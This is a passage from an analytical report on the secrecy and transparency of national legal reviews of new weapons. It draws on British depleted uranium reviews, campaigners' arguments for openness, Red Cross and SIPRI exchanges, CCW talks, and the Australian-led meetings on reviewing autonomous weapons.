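| Criteria | Weak for general rules, stronger for numerical thresholds | None | Moderate |
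| Test methods | Moderate | Moderate if the company devised the tests | Weak |
| Findings | Weak for a plain approval, stronger for conditions and rejections | Weak | Moderate |
| Evidence | Strong for current weapons | Strong | Strong for the reasoning, weak for test data |

A state cannot announce that it has reviewed a secret weapon without revealing that the weapon exists. When a weapon is publicly known, disclosing whether it has been reviewed is harmless, and Britain has done so even for its nuclear warheads. In *Information regarding Article 36 reviews of new weapons* (2020), a reply sent within about two weeks of an access request, Ministry of Defence officials confirmed that they had never reviewed the warheads under Article 36. They cited no exemption and explained that Britain had ratified the Protocol on the understanding that its new rules apply only to conventional weapons.

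Secrecy about review procedures is the hardest kind to defend. Nine governments described their procedures to Boulanin and Verbruggen, and none has since blamed a military setback on that disclosure. The British paper also describes when lawyers become involved in a purchase and how they handle urgent requests (orally if necessary, with full written advice to follow), information that an enemy could do very little with.

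Criteria are nearly as safe to publish, because most of them are interpretations of public treaties. Numerical thresholds are more sensitive. If a state published the highest failure rate it would accept, an enemy would learn something about every weapon that had passed. The United States took that risk when it published a maximum failure rate for cluster munitions.

Publishing a bare approval of a weapon already in service reveals little, since people will assume that the lawyers agreed to it, whereas a rejection may reveal a design fault or a capability the army wanted but lacks. Security therefore gives governments a respectable reason to publish approvals and withhold rejections, but a government that only wanted to look good would do the same.

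The case for secrecy is strongest for evidence, such as failure rates, but it weakens as the evidence ages. Failure rates are useful to an enemy while the weapon is in use and to a competitor while the design still sells. Thirty years after an army has scrapped a missile, neither concern has much force, and legal confidentiality is the only remaining argument for secrecy.

Belgium restricts access to review records that it does not classify, so classification cannot be the whole explanation. The Belgian government does not say why it restricts them. The files may contain manufacturers' data or advice that the lawyers regard as confidential. Ordinary bureaucratic caution may also be a reason. The British ministry's 2016 paper is on the government's public website, but it opens with a notice forbidding readers to copy it or send it outside the ministry without permission.

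### Explanations that governments do not offer

A government may also fail to publish a review because it never carried one out. Before the 2012 review of Charm-3, Harvey had told members of Parliament that an earlier review had found depleted uranium rounds acceptable under the Geneva Conventions. According to the organisation Article 36, it then emerged that this earlier review had never happened. Harvey apologised for what he called an error made in good faith, and ordered a real review. The ministry had a legal excuse, since it had acquired the round before Britain ratified the Protocol. More than 1,800 other weapons and systems in the British inventory also predated the duty to review. Even so, a rule that ministers must publish any review they rely on would have exposed Harvey's mistake at once.

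The simplest way to tell whether a government reviews weapons in secret or not at all is to ask how many reviews it carries out each year. Sweden discloses this figure, which reveals nothing about any weapon. A government that reviews weapons in secret could give a similar figure, but one that conducts no reviews could not do so honestly. A refusal would not prove that there are no reviews, but the government would have only a weak security argument for refusing.

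A shortage of staff is another plausible reason for not publishing reviews. In 2016 the British legal team had three lawyers, who normally served for three years, and two of them had to sign every review. Removing secrets from a long technical opinion takes time that such a team may not have. However, no official statement gives this reason, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. If staffing were the main obstacle, governments would still publish whatever takes the least work, such as a procedure they have already written down or a one-line finding, but most publish neither.

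Fear of embarrassment has somewhat better support. The Dutch say that they consider "potential publicity concerns" in both the review and the final decision, so their officials already think about how a weapon will look to the public. *Ministry of Defence accused of trying to manage the public and political* (2012), an article by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, reports a more serious accusation from the Campaign Against Depleted Uranium. The campaign said the British ministry had known since the early 1970s that the public would find depleted uranium weapons unacceptable, and had spent over 30 years managing opinion about them. The campaign opposed these weapons, and its report concerns public relations in general, not the secrecy of reviews.

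Fear of litigation overlaps with the official reason of legal privilege, which exists partly to protect people in court. The fear is also realistic. The research report that Falconer would not publish had come up in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, a case about British arms exports. A published weapons review would give claimants material without their having to sue for it first.

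Old reviews would help to separate these motives from the official ones. A government that is protecting performance data and trade secrets should be willing to release reviews of weapons it retired long ago, while one that fears embarrassment will release the approvals and withhold the rejections, however old. The few reviews whose results are public, on Charm-3, the sniper's bullet and the shotgun, are all approvals of controversial weapons. That fits a concern for reputation better than a concern for secrets, but three cases from two countries are too few to be conclusive.

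Finally, governments may publish little because hardly anyone asks, though people have asked in Britain. Article 36's *Call for increased transparency in UK weapons reviews* records that campaigners and members of Parliament wrote to Harvey asking for transparency while the Charm-3 review was pending. Harvey said he ordered the review because of concerns in Parliament and civil society. In 2016 the ministry noted that academics and non-governmental organisations were increasingly interested in reviews. This kind of pressure produced a public summary, but not the review itself.

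Most other countries show little sign of similar pressure. Sweden and New Zealand would be the best places to look, because both let the public request review records. If their authorities have received many requests and refused most of them, secrecy is the obstacle. If they have received almost none, some files may be closed only because nobody has asked to see them.

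## The case for opening weapons reviews to the public

In Britain, the organisation Article 36 has been the most persistent in asking to see weapons reviews. It considers the way states carry out their duty to review new weapons "woefully inadequate". Article 36 and allied campaigners and scholars argue that, because the reviewer and the buyer belong to the same ministry, reviews may lean towards approval as well as contain mistakes. Outsiders cannot correct these problems if the reviews are kept private.

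Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012) make the fullest case for opening reviews to the public in *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*. Two of the four, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, ran the advocacy group Article 36, so the paper is advocacy as well as scholarship. They think that once a state has spent years and a great deal of money on a weapon, its military lawyers may feel strong pressure to defend it, even if nobody says so. The evidence may also favour approval, because an army can state a weapon's advantages with confidence on the day of the review, while damage to health may take decades to document. A reviewer who accepts the army's word on the advantages but demands proof of the harm will therefore approve almost any weapon.

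The history of British depleted uranium rounds gives this some support. According to *Managing Acceptability* (Kellay, 2012), a report for the Campaign Against Depleted Uranium, safety officials warned about the danger of inhaling the dust early in the weapon's development and asked for a prompt assessment. The ministry postponed the assessment until it had tested the weapon's military value. When trials in 1975 and 1976 went well, staff concentrated on managing the concerns rather than measuring the risk. Kellay wrote as an opponent of the weapon. The events also long predate Britain's formal review system, so they are evidence about the ministry rather than its lawyers. Reviewers inside a ministry can also be strict, as the Dutch ones show.

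### Lessons from medicines and other regulated products

Campaigners often compare weapons with products the public buys. Article 36's *'Virtually no public scrutiny'* (2015) summarises a 2015 interview in which Nash said that the public has far less scrutiny over how new weapons are developed than over how medicines or most consumer goods are. Nash also suggested that landmines and cluster munitions might never have come into use if governments that took humanitarian concerns seriously had reviewed them openly.

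After widespread use of tear gas in Northern Ireland in the late 1960s, a committee appointed by the British government and led by Himsworth concluded that officials approving such chemicals should treat them more like drugs than weapons. Rappert and colleagues suggest that this might require the state to test a weapon before deployment in a way that outsiders could examine, and to monitor its effects afterwards, as health authorities monitor the side effects of medicines. The state would also publish its criteria and the evidence for its decision.

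The differences between weapons and medicines both support and weaken the case for publishing weapons reviews. Moyes and Nash (2012) point out that a government approving a drug worries about harming its own citizens, whereas the victims of its weapons usually live in other countries. That strengthens the case for outside scrutiny, because the people at risk cannot vote against the government that approves the weapons. It may also explain why so few voters demand such scrutiny. But an enemy could study a published weapons review to learn how to defeat the weapon, a risk that drug trials don't carry.

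Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic examined the comparison more systematically, together with Article 36. They looked at how the European Union and the UK regulate police use of less-lethal weapons, nuclear power, medicines and pesticides. Regulators in all these fields have to write workable rules about dangers to health that they only partly understand. In April 2016, Article 36 published the initial findings in a briefing paper for CCW delegates. Weapons reviews, it suggested, could benefit from:

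- experts from several disciplines
- careful assessment of the effects on human health
- several phases of analysis
- automatic repeat reviews, with an extra one when new evidence of harm appears
- independent bodies that help to enforce compliance
- clear political accountability for the outcome
- "considering making certain results or processes public".

The last item is the most tentative, and the briefing does not specify which results or processes it covers. Most of the other items would work without publication. An independent body could read a complete review file and order a new test without releasing anything to the public. The clinic's initial findings therefore support outside checking more clearly than they support public disclosure.

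Mines Action Canada, another disarmament group, made a more modest request at the CCW talks in 2016. It asked states to share their criteria and standards, without requesting findings or test data. It called states' reluctance to discuss their procedures a significant obstacle to preventing harm from new weapons.

### The attempt to open the Charm-3 review

Article 36's campaign in Britain began with the missing review of Charm-3. Nobody had requested one, according to *UK minister sorry for misleading Parliament over depleted uranium* (2011), Physics Today's summary of a Guardian story. Article 36 then used the access-to-information law to ask the ministry which weapons it had reviewed, a list that would have been the lowest level of disclosure.

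Harvey assured Parliament that every weapon entering service since 1999 had been formally reviewed, but he did not provide a list. In a statement on Charm-3, he later said that routine reviews dated from Britain's ratification of the Protocol in January 1998. A list would have settled whether the ministry reviewed weapons that entered service between those two dates, which remains unclear.

When Article 36 joined the February 2012 letter asking Harvey to open the new review, it argued that a state has a moral duty to understand the risks of its weapons as well as a legal duty to review them. It also argued that society should have some oversight of how it is acceptable "to kill and injure people in our name". A written answer from May 2012, reproduced in Battle Updates (2012), shows that the MP Katy Clark had asked when the review would be finished. Harvey expected it by 1 June, and announced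 the result on 12 July.

Harvey published a summary but not the review itself. He called the exercise "a special case", which discouraged anyone from treating it as a precedent. His statement mentions no evidence from the campaigners and no chance for them to comment before the decision. The campaigners learned much more than they would have without asking, but too late to influence the result.

The case for openness holds only if outsiders can find errors in reviews, reviewers respond when someone exposes an error, and governments can safely release enough information for this to happen.

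### Errors that outsiders have found

Outsiders have caught governments making unsupported claims about weapons. For years, British ministers said they had "carefully weighed" the military usefulness of cluster munitions against the risk to civilians. In a 2005 report for the charity Landmine Action, Rappert showed that the government could not point to any data it had gathered on the harm these weapons did.

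The best technical example is from 2007, when governments were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions. One proposal assumed that bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism were safe enough to keep. Norwegian People's Aid studied how reliably one such bomblet, the M85, had worked in the field, and Rappert and colleagues credit its report with helping negotiators decide the question. However, it did the study with the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, so the example does not show amateurs correcting experts. The study also relied on evidence from bomblets that armies had already used.

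Neither example concerns a weapons review. The Charm-3 statement comes closer, because it gave readers some reasoning to dispute. Harvey wrote that no alternative tank round had been shown to have a comparable effect. Two months later, Kellay reported that a tungsten round fired from a German smoothbore gun had performed better than Charm-3. Both could be right, since British tanks have a rifled gun that cannot fire the German round. But whether the comparison includes other guns matters legally, because the rule against unnecessary suffering takes military need into account. If the reviewers considered only ammunition that fitted the existing gun, their legal judgement depended partly on an old purchasing decision.

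Kellay also questions the medical reasoning. Harvey said scientists had found no proven link between depleted uranium and a significant risk to public health. Kellay points out that nobody had done a large study of exposed civilians. Tests on veterans had found no detectable depleted uranium in their urine, but people who live for years beside a contaminated site may be exposed differently. The ministry may still have been right about the risk.

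Outsiders would probably be less effective before a weapon enters service, when they have no field data of their own. *In Weapons Advocacy as in Health, Prevention is Better Than Cure*, an article on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that campaigners usually condemn weapons already in wide use, because testimony and statistics about victims create a sense of urgency. A published review of a new weapon might therefore attract little attention. Campaigners also have small budgets and make mistakes. Rappert and colleagues cite the once prominent claim, extrapolated from limited data, that there were 110 million landmines in the ground.

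### How governments respond to exposure

Pressure led the British ministry to carry out the Charm-3 review. A decade earlier, concern among veterans and the public had led it to set up a research programme on depleted uranium, overseen by an independent board. The board concluded that the lessons should be applied early in the development of alternative weapons, and the programme started research into less toxic ones. But only one of the programme's twelve research topics dealt with health effects, and that was a review of existing literature.

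Charm-3 stayed in service throughout. The UK government's *UK depleted uranium (DU) munitions policy and development* attributes the claims of serious harm to "a very small number of people" and says that most scientists and international agencies dispute them. By then, replacing the weapon would also have been expensive. Kellay reports that it would have required a new gun, a new firing system and a different ammunition store. Rappert and colleagues describe this as a general dilemma, which they take from the writer David Collingridge: technology is easy to control early on, when nobody can prove the harm, and difficult to control later, when the harm is obvious. This dilemma is a good reason for a state to publish criteria before it commits to a design.

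No state is known to have reversed a weapons review because of outside scrutiny. The Charm-3 review is the clearest case of a contested review, and its conclusion stands. Rappert and colleagues found "few if any examples" of states revisiting their reviews after evidence of unacceptable harm. The opinion that the Dutch commission rewrote in 2015 might be an exception, but Boulanin and Verbruggen do not say why it was changed. Campaigners can fairly reply that secrecy would hide other revisions, but the premise that outside scrutiny changes reviews would still be untested.

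Cluster munitions are the most difficult example for Nash's claim that better reviews might have kept them out of use. By Article 36's own account, people had voiced concerns about them since the 1970s, but the British government acknowledged that the harm was unacceptable only after thousands of civilian casualties and a long campaign. Publicity alone achieved little for three decades. A duty to publish the evidence might have worked faster, since it would have shown that the government had none.

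### How much outsiders would need to see

How much a government must release depends on the kind of error outsiders are trying to find. An outside lawyer needs only the criteria to challenge a legal interpretation. Harvey's summary contained no performance figures, but it was enough to start an argument about alternative ammunition and missing medical studies. The premise that governments can safely release enough information is strong for errors of this kind.

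The case for opening reviews to the public is weaker for technical errors. An engineer who suspects that a missile misses more often than the reviewers believed needs the test results, which states have the strongest reason to keep secret. Some of this information becomes safer to release over time. In 2003, Britain gave the United Nations Environment Programme the locations where its tanks had fired depleted uranium in Iraq, and it later released some of them under its access-to-information law. The United States refused to provide its own, although its forces had fired far more. This difference suggests that the decision depended on policy as well as on the danger of disclosure. For a weapon still in use, an independent inspector with access to the full file would be better able than the public to find a technical error.

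### "Transparency is not enough"

Some campaigners worry that governments could treat openness about weapons reviews as sufficient. In 2015, several governments presented legal reviews as a way to deal with autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2015) supported greater transparency but told the CCW talks that it was "not nearly enough". Struyk (2016) explained why in *Transparency is not enough*, a speech for the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

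Struyk welcomed more open reviews but feared that governments would offer them in place of a ban on autonomous weapons. Reviewers apply existing law, but Struyk wanted states to ask whether a machine should decide to kill at all, and how such weapons would affect international security. Publishing a careful legal opinion could make the matter look settled when these questions had not been answered. Struyk also worried about delay, because improving reviews worldwide would take years, and thought that states could not undo the development of autonomous weapons.

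This is an objection to relying on reviews, and it gives no reason to keep them secret. Struyk complained that outsiders "just don't know" whether reviewers consider the principles of humanity and the public conscience. Outsiders could check this if states published their criteria. If the criteria left out these principles, campaigners would have better evidence that states need a new treaty. Openness could still become a substitute for a treaty, since a government under pressure may find it easier to publish its procedure than to give up a weapon.

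Struyk proposed pursuing openness and a ban separately or in parallel. Article 36 agreed, and Nash spoke on the same panel, according to the event's flyer, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Transparency is Not Enough* (2016). Article 36 had already proposed, in its *Statement to session on 'way ahead'*, that the CCW discuss reviews of all weapons separately from its work on autonomous ones. In *Autonomous weapons systems and transparency*, Knuckey (2016) also argued that states should not wait to settle the ethical and legal disputes before discussing what information to share, with whom and why.

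Mines Action Canada insisted that work on weapons reviews must not distract from work on autonomous weapons, because the two compete for the same diplomats' time. The Group of Governmental Experts has nonetheless included reviews in its draft text on autonomous weapons.

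## The case for exchange among states, and what the attempts have produced

As a middle course between secrecy and publication, governments could tell one another how they review weapons without revealing their findings or evidence on any particular weapon. The Red Cross, SIPRI, Argentina and Australia have each promoted a version of this, in which states would share procedures, criteria and sometimes test methods, mainly with other states.

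Boulanin argued in 2015 that even a state that would never release an individual review could describe its review mechanism. Doing so would show that it took the law seriously and help other states set up their own mechanisms. Boulanin hoped for "a virtuous circle" in which governments that exchanged information would gradually agree on how to interpret Article 36 and, as a result, trust the reviews more.

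### What governments could learn from one another

Some states that do not review weapons may be unaware of the duty or unsure what it involves. Boulanin thought others might lack the money, lawyers or technical experts, or might trust the countries that sell them weapons to have checked already. Exchange would most help the states that lack knowledge, since an official who has never seen a review can adapt another country's written instructions, but it would not pay for an engineer to read the test results. At a United Nations event in October 2024, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC unit that deals with arms, therefore called for financial support as well as cooperation (UNODA, *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing*, 2024).

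Supporters also expect exchange to reduce suspicion. Wolf and colleagues write that reviews can serve as a confidence-building measure when states share information about them. Diplomats use that term for steps that reduce mistrust between governments. If a government explains that its forces receive no autonomous weapon until lawyers and engineers have examined how it recognises targets, neighbouring states have some reason to think that the government will not field one carelessly.

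They still have to take the description on trust, and official descriptions do not always agree. Boulanin's 2015 paper described the assessments of Germany's steering group as non-binding recommendations. Two years later, the SIPRI compendium described them as binding unless someone overruled them. Germany may have changed its rules or only its wording, and a foreign ministry would have to ask to find out.

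Gisel raised a more basic difficulty at the 2024 event, arguing that reviews of weapons based on new technologies will be useful only if states first reach some common understanding of how the law applies to such weapons. Two ministries with identical review committees could still disagree about an autonomous drone because one believes the law requires a person to approve each target and the other does not. They would discover this difference only by comparing their review criteria.

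Governments can do that without discussing real weapons. For the CCW session of August and September 2026, UNODA lists four morning workshops by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, open to all delegates. Each used realistic scenarios involving the possible use of autonomous weapons and included legal questions for discussion. An official can explain how a government would judge a hypothetical weapon without revealing anything about the weapons it owns.

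### The Red Cross conferences and the ICRC guide

The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where governments meet the ICRC and the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, addressed weapons reviews in 1999 and 2003. The 2003 conference called for rigorous reviews by experts from several disciplines, as Article 36 reports. It also invited states to work with the ICRC on a voluntary exchange of experience with their review procedures, but the invitation did not cover the reviews' findings.

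Lawand's 2006 guide is the most useful product of this period. Lawand drew on the national procedures available to the ICRC to advise governments on which weapons to review, what data to collect, who should sit on the reviewing body and how it should reach decisions.

Anyone can read the guide, so a government that has never attended a meeting can still learn from those that answered the ICRC. Rain Liivoja, a law professor who has attended the Group of Governmental Experts as both an academic and a government delegate, discusses it in the *AWS Legal Review Series*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy. Liivoja writes that for many years the guide was one of the few public resources on reviews, which shows how little governments had published themselves.

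### SIPRI's seminar and the CCW sessions

In September 2015, SIPRI tried a small closed meeting, a two-day seminar in Stockholm with funding from the German foreign office. It asked participants from France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK and the US to share their experience of reviews and discuss the problems that autonomous weapons create. The seminar followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

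The public record is therefore Boulanin's paper, which gives the author's own conclusions and describes several national mechanisms in an annex. The paper advises states to begin a review as early as the first study of a weapon and to keep a written record so that nobody overlooks the restrictions. It also recommends training lawyers in the technology and engineers in the law. Readers cannot tell which of the six governments already did these things.

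The CCW talks were far larger, and many delegations' statements went online. In 2015 six states briefly outlined their procedures there. Article 36 names them as Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the UK and the US. The British government also reported a separate meeting on reviews.

In April 2016, 94 countries attended the talks, and the organisers set aside a morning for states to present their procedures. The four scheduled speakers were an ICRC representative and three academics, but 22 states then spoke from the floor. Wareham's account of the session shows how much the detail varied. Belgium shared a presentation by its review commission, Germany circulated a paper on its steering group, and Britain outlined the five main areas its reviewers consider. Japan, which is not among the twenty states Jevglevskaja counted, said its legal team shares a review internally at each phase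 of an acquisition. Wareham reports only one statement from Russia, that it strictly complied with its obligation.

The United States wanted the CCW to develop best practices from such accounts, and the Netherlands proposed a guide. China saw some value in reviews but noted the "deficiencies" of relying on "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms", and Brazil agreed.

India asked the governments that conduct reviews how many times they had rejected a weapon, and Wareham records no answer. The number might have understated how often reviewers object, as the early warnings in the Dutch system suggest, but it would still have been better evidence that reviews have consequences than a description of who sits on the committee.

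### Argentina's questionnaire

Argentina thought that exchange should serve countries that buy their weapons abroad. It gave the Group of Governmental Experts a paper on strengthening reviews in 2018, followed by a list of questions for every state, the *Questionnaire on the Legal Review Mechanisms of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2019). The questionnaire distinguishes reviews by when they take place. Importing states mostly review weapons when they acquire them. In Argentina's view, these reviews lack some of the technological and scientific elements of reviews that follow a weapon through its development. Argentina suggested that states begin by compiling good national practices for reviewing purchases, and hoped for some eventual standardisation.

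Fourteen questions are for states that have a review mechanism. Most concern procedure and criteria, such as the legal basis of the mechanism, the kinds of expert involved, whether the decision is binding and whether reviewers consider human rights law. In a few that go further, Argentina asked whether states keep a record of completed reviews, take account of a review that another country has already done, and had ever rejected the purchase of a weapon. This last question is close to India's, but a government could answer it with one word.

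States without a mechanism were asked whether they had any other way of checking a new weapon and whether they were setting up a formal one. Their replies could have been the most valuable of all, because a government that wrote "no, but we are drafting a regulation" would have explained its silence.

Argentina reminded the parties to the Protocol of their duty under Article 84 to share laws and regulations, and asked them to email their replies to its foreign ministry and copy its mission in Geneva. It set no deadline and did not say whether it would publish the answers. Neither a count of the replies nor the compendium Argentina wanted appears to be public. The questionnaire is therefore good evidence of what one government considered reasonable to ask, but it doesn't show how much other governments were willing to disclose.

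Not everyone shares Argentina's wish for standardisation. McClelland argued that a uniform system would make it harder for a state to fit reviews into how it acquires weapons. Parks, who wrote the two published American reviews, thought that having a review programme mattered more than its form. Boulanin quotes both and agrees that no single model suits everyone, since a guideline written around large defence ministries might discourage small ones from starting reviews. A collection of examples would avoid this problem, because a small state could copy from the state whose system most resembles its own.

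### The Australian-led meetings

Australia has made the most sustained attempt. The Australian Defence Force hosted the first of three meetings on the review of autonomous weapons in Sydney on 28–30 March 2023. To prepare for it, researchers condensed states' written submissions to the CCW talks into 18 points. Sanders and Cavdarski report that state representatives, academics and people from industry then refined and expanded these into 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice", which the organisers published with the report of the meeting. The ICRC also took part.

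Because the discussion started from public statements, nobody had to reveal anything to join. The participants also raised questions that written procedures seldom mention, such as which changes to an autonomous weapon should trigger another review, how much reviewers need to know about where soldiers will use it, and where a review ends and legal advice to commanders begins. According to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, they concluded that better information-sharing was key to persuading all states to conduct reviews.

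Sanders and Cavdarski expected a broader range of states at the second meeting, which Colonel Damian Copeland chaired in Sydney on 16–18 April 2024. The experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK and the US. Government experts spent the first day describing their national practices, which Wolf and colleagues summarise in the public report. The participants then discussed how to adapt reviews to autonomous weapons. They considered the role of industry, the security of the weapons, definitions of key terms and transparency.

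By then, the list of good practices had developed into draft elements with commentaries and questions for discussion, according to Australia's report on *Bringing IHL home*, a 2019 Red Cross resolution about applying the law of war at national level. Wolf and colleagues dealt with these separately from the meeting report. There is no sign that governments have since endorsed a final version, so the 2023 list remains a set of suggestions by experts, some of whom work for governments.

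In August 2024 Australia also submitted a working paper on the first two meetings to the Group of Governmental Experts, according to UNODA's list of documents. Australia and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security then organised the third meeting in Geneva on 10–11 March 2025. The UN's events calendar lists the venue as the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in the city (*Expert Meeting on Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). Many governments that could not send a lawyer to Sydney have diplomats in Geneva, so moving the meeting there made it easier for new states to attend.

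The stated aim of the Geneva meeting was to improve reviews by having states voluntarily share their practices. Government experts again gave presentations on the first day, some specifically about AI-enabled systems, and the ICRC, academics and civil society groups described their work in support of reviews. That September the organisers published a report, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, with a summary of the national presentations. Its abstract does not mention the elements of good practice. The emphasis seems to have shifted from drafting a common list to hearing from individual governments.

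Over three years the meetings moved from a military host in Sydney to a UN building in Geneva, and each produced a public report. The group writing the reports has changed less. The University of Queensland's *Research Papers* lists four authors for the 2023 report, all of whom also worked on the 2024 one. This continuity helps because nobody has to start again each year, but it also means the exchange depends heavily on one government's interest and one group of scholars.

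Australia does not appear to have convened a fourth meeting in 2026, but the ICRC held an expert exchange on weapons reviews in Kyiv on 15 April that year. Legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts considered what happens to reviews when weapons come from many scattered developers, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from Harvard Law School's programme on armed conflict (HLS PILAC). Most national procedures rely on a single purchasing office to notify the lawyers, so older descriptions of them hardly cover this situation.

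### A UN portal and the 2026 Review Conference

Descriptions of national procedures are scattered across meeting reports, working papers and old statements. In October 2024 Beyza Unal, an official at UNODA, said the office was building a portal for sharing information about legal reviews and expected it to open in 2025. The portal would let officials in a newly interested country quickly find information that Jevglevskaja needed interviews and conference archives to establish, but only where governments choose to submit it.

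In 2023 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts cautiously encouraged exchange, agreeing by consensus that "the exchange of relevant best practices between States could enhance" reviews of autonomous weapons. Liivoja calls this language muted and attributes it to the security and commercial concerns that many states repeatedly raised. The draft text of December 2025 dropped the word "best" and referred only to "relevant practices".

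The Group had a three-year mandate to work out the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* says states wanted it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, and to report to the next CCW Review Conference at the end of 2026 regardless. The conference met in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026, the dates given in *Seventh CCW Review Conference* by the disarmament project Reaching Critical Will. The conference gave the Group two more years to draft an instrument but did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

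Any clause on exchange is therefore still provisional. Making the December wording legally binding would change little, because a treaty that only encourages states to exchange practices leaves each government free not to.

### Have the exchanges reached new states?

One objection to voluntary exchange is that it attracts governments that were already open. The table compares the states that took part in SIPRI's seminar, the CCW discussions of 2015, the SIPRI compendium and the second Sydney meeting.

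| State | Stockholm seminar, 2015 | Outline at the CCW, 2015 | SIPRI compendium, 2017 | Sydney meeting, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sweden | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | No | Yes | Yes | No |
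| New Zealand | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Norway | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Belgium | No | No | Yes | No |
| France | Yes | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | No | No | No | Yes |

Only thirteen states appear, nine of them more than once. All except Singapore were on Jevglevskaja's list of states that review weapons or say they do. None of the thirteen is in Africa or Latin America. Wolf and colleagues are open about this, and write that the second Sydney meeting helped to consolidate a community of "like-minded States" and practitioners.

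The politics of autonomous weapons explains part of the pattern. Liivoja recalls that the governments keenest on reviews in the early CCW talks also firmly opposed any new binding rules. This fed the fear, which Struyk shared, that reviews would replace a ban. Liivoja thinks states never had to choose between reviews and a ban, since a state needs reviews to find out whether a weapon would break a new treaty.

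Some of that suspicion seems to have faded. Brazil sided with China in doubting reviews in 2016, but in August 2024 it joined France and Japan in hosting an event on best practices and national approaches to reviews, according to UNODA. This suggests that a government can move from questioning reviews to promoting discussion of them, though it does not mean that Brazil has changed its own system.

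The record also suggests a trade-off between how many states take part and how much detail they discuss. The CCW reached nearly a hundred countries, including sceptics such as China and India, but most of those that spoke about their reviews said only a few sentences. The meetings in Stockholm and Sydney, with six and eight states, could spend days on how to test software or when to repeat a review. Even there, states seem to have discussed only procedures, criteria and methods. The organisers did not ask for findings, and there is no public evidence that any government disclosed one.

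Sharing procedures may be enough to spread good practice. A state that wants to start reviewing weapons needs a model procedure and a list of questions, and it can now find both without knowing how Norway judged a particular missile.

The claim that exchange builds confidence has much less support. Confidence-building measures are supposed to reassure governments that distrust one another, but most of the states in Sydney were allies or close partners with little to fear from one another's weapons. Russia and China did not attend. Testing the claim would require a case in which a government worried less about a rival's weapon after hearing how the rival had reviewed it, and no such case is known.

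Documents have lasted better than meetings. Lawand's guide was still used as a reference two decades after the ICRC published it, whereas Argentina's questionnaire had no visible successor. Sanders and Cavdarski suggested that states might develop a permanent mechanism for exchange, which would not depend on a willing host, but states have not done so.

Exchange should lead more states to review their weapons, or to review them better, and the evidence that it does is encouraging but thin. Liivoja reports that while the Group of Governmental Experts was meeting, Estonia and Finland formalised their review procedures, France issued instructions to guide its reviews, and several other states updated their guidelines. Estonia was not among the twenty states on Jevglevskaja's list, so it may add to the known total. France had already attended the Stockholm seminar, and Finland had already claimed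 at the CCW to comply with Article 36, so these two states made an existing practice, or at least a professed one, more definite.

Liivoja links these reforms to the CCW debate but warns that the correlation does not prove causation. Heavy arms purchases after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for example, could also have led defence ministries to reform their procedures. If exchange did help, the broad and shallow CCW discussions are more likely to have been the cause than the detailed Australian ones, since neither Estonia nor Finland attended the 2024 Sydney meeting. Raising the subject year after year may do more to make governments act than having experts who already agree on its importance compare methods in detail.

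Article 36 argued in 2016 that national reviews were so opaque that it would be hard to tell whether efforts to spread them were producing common standards. A ministry could endorse all 30 elements of good practice without following them. A published procedure from a state that previously had none would be firmer evidence than an endorsement, particularly if its officials named the guide or meeting they had learned from.

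## Sharing tied to sales, joint testing and treaty reports

A government that attends a meeting on weapons reviews can ignore what it hears, but one that is buying a missile needs the seller's data for its own review. Allies that use one another's ammunition also need specific information, as do laboratories that want to compare results. Some arms control treaties go further and require governments to report to one another every year.

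### What buyers and allies pass on

The United States classifies the records of its weapon reviews, but when it exports a weapon, it can give the buyer some information from the legal review. Boulanin and Verbruggen do not report what that information includes or how many buyers have received it.

The American military departments share reviews with each other more routinely. The Army, Navy and Air Force each review their own weapons, and their lawyers often send reviews to colleagues who may have to assess something similar. They also ask lawyers elsewhere in the Department of Defense to endorse their opinions. If the Navy decides to buy a weapon that the Army has already reviewed, it still needs its own review. Its lawyers can save time by starting from the Army's reasoning, but they remain responsible for the conclusion.

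Dutch reviewers may go further and treat a foreign government's assessment as an assurance that a weapon is lawful, if that government is willing to substantiate it or if they have enough experience of how that government handles international law and weapons reviews. They never accept a manufacturer's legal assurance on its own, but the exporting country's government may also want the sale. Asking for substantiation guards against that bias, whereas relying on past experience could let the Dutch accept a trusted ally's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

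New Zealand's reviewers must consider other states' reviews and how those states use the weapon. Few reviews are public, so allies presumably supply some in confidence. Belgium's commission may rely on other countries' test results. Belgian legal advisers may also have to give a quick opinion when troops abroad need to use another state's weapons or ammunition. Norway's reviewers look for problems that could arise because an ally has different legal obligations or interprets the same ones differently. To do that well, they need to know the ally's criteria.

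A state's legal finding on a weapon is less useful to states with different laws. An American approval of a cluster munition would not help New Zealand, which has joined the 2008 treaty banning such weapons. Test results are more useful to other states, because the share of bomblets that fail to explode doesn't depend on which treaties the buyer has signed. The United States also lets allied governments use its major test ranges.

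The evidence for all this comes from governments' descriptions of their own rules. There is no public case of a buyer changing its decision because of a seller's review.

### A common test for non-lethal projectiles

The best-documented joint work concerns projectiles such as sponge grenades, which police and soldiers fire to stop people without killing them. Reviewers need to know how badly a hit would injure someone, but they cannot test the projectiles on volunteers. Laboratories therefore fire at physical stand-ins called surrogates, as Belgium's military academy does, or simulate the impact with numerical models.

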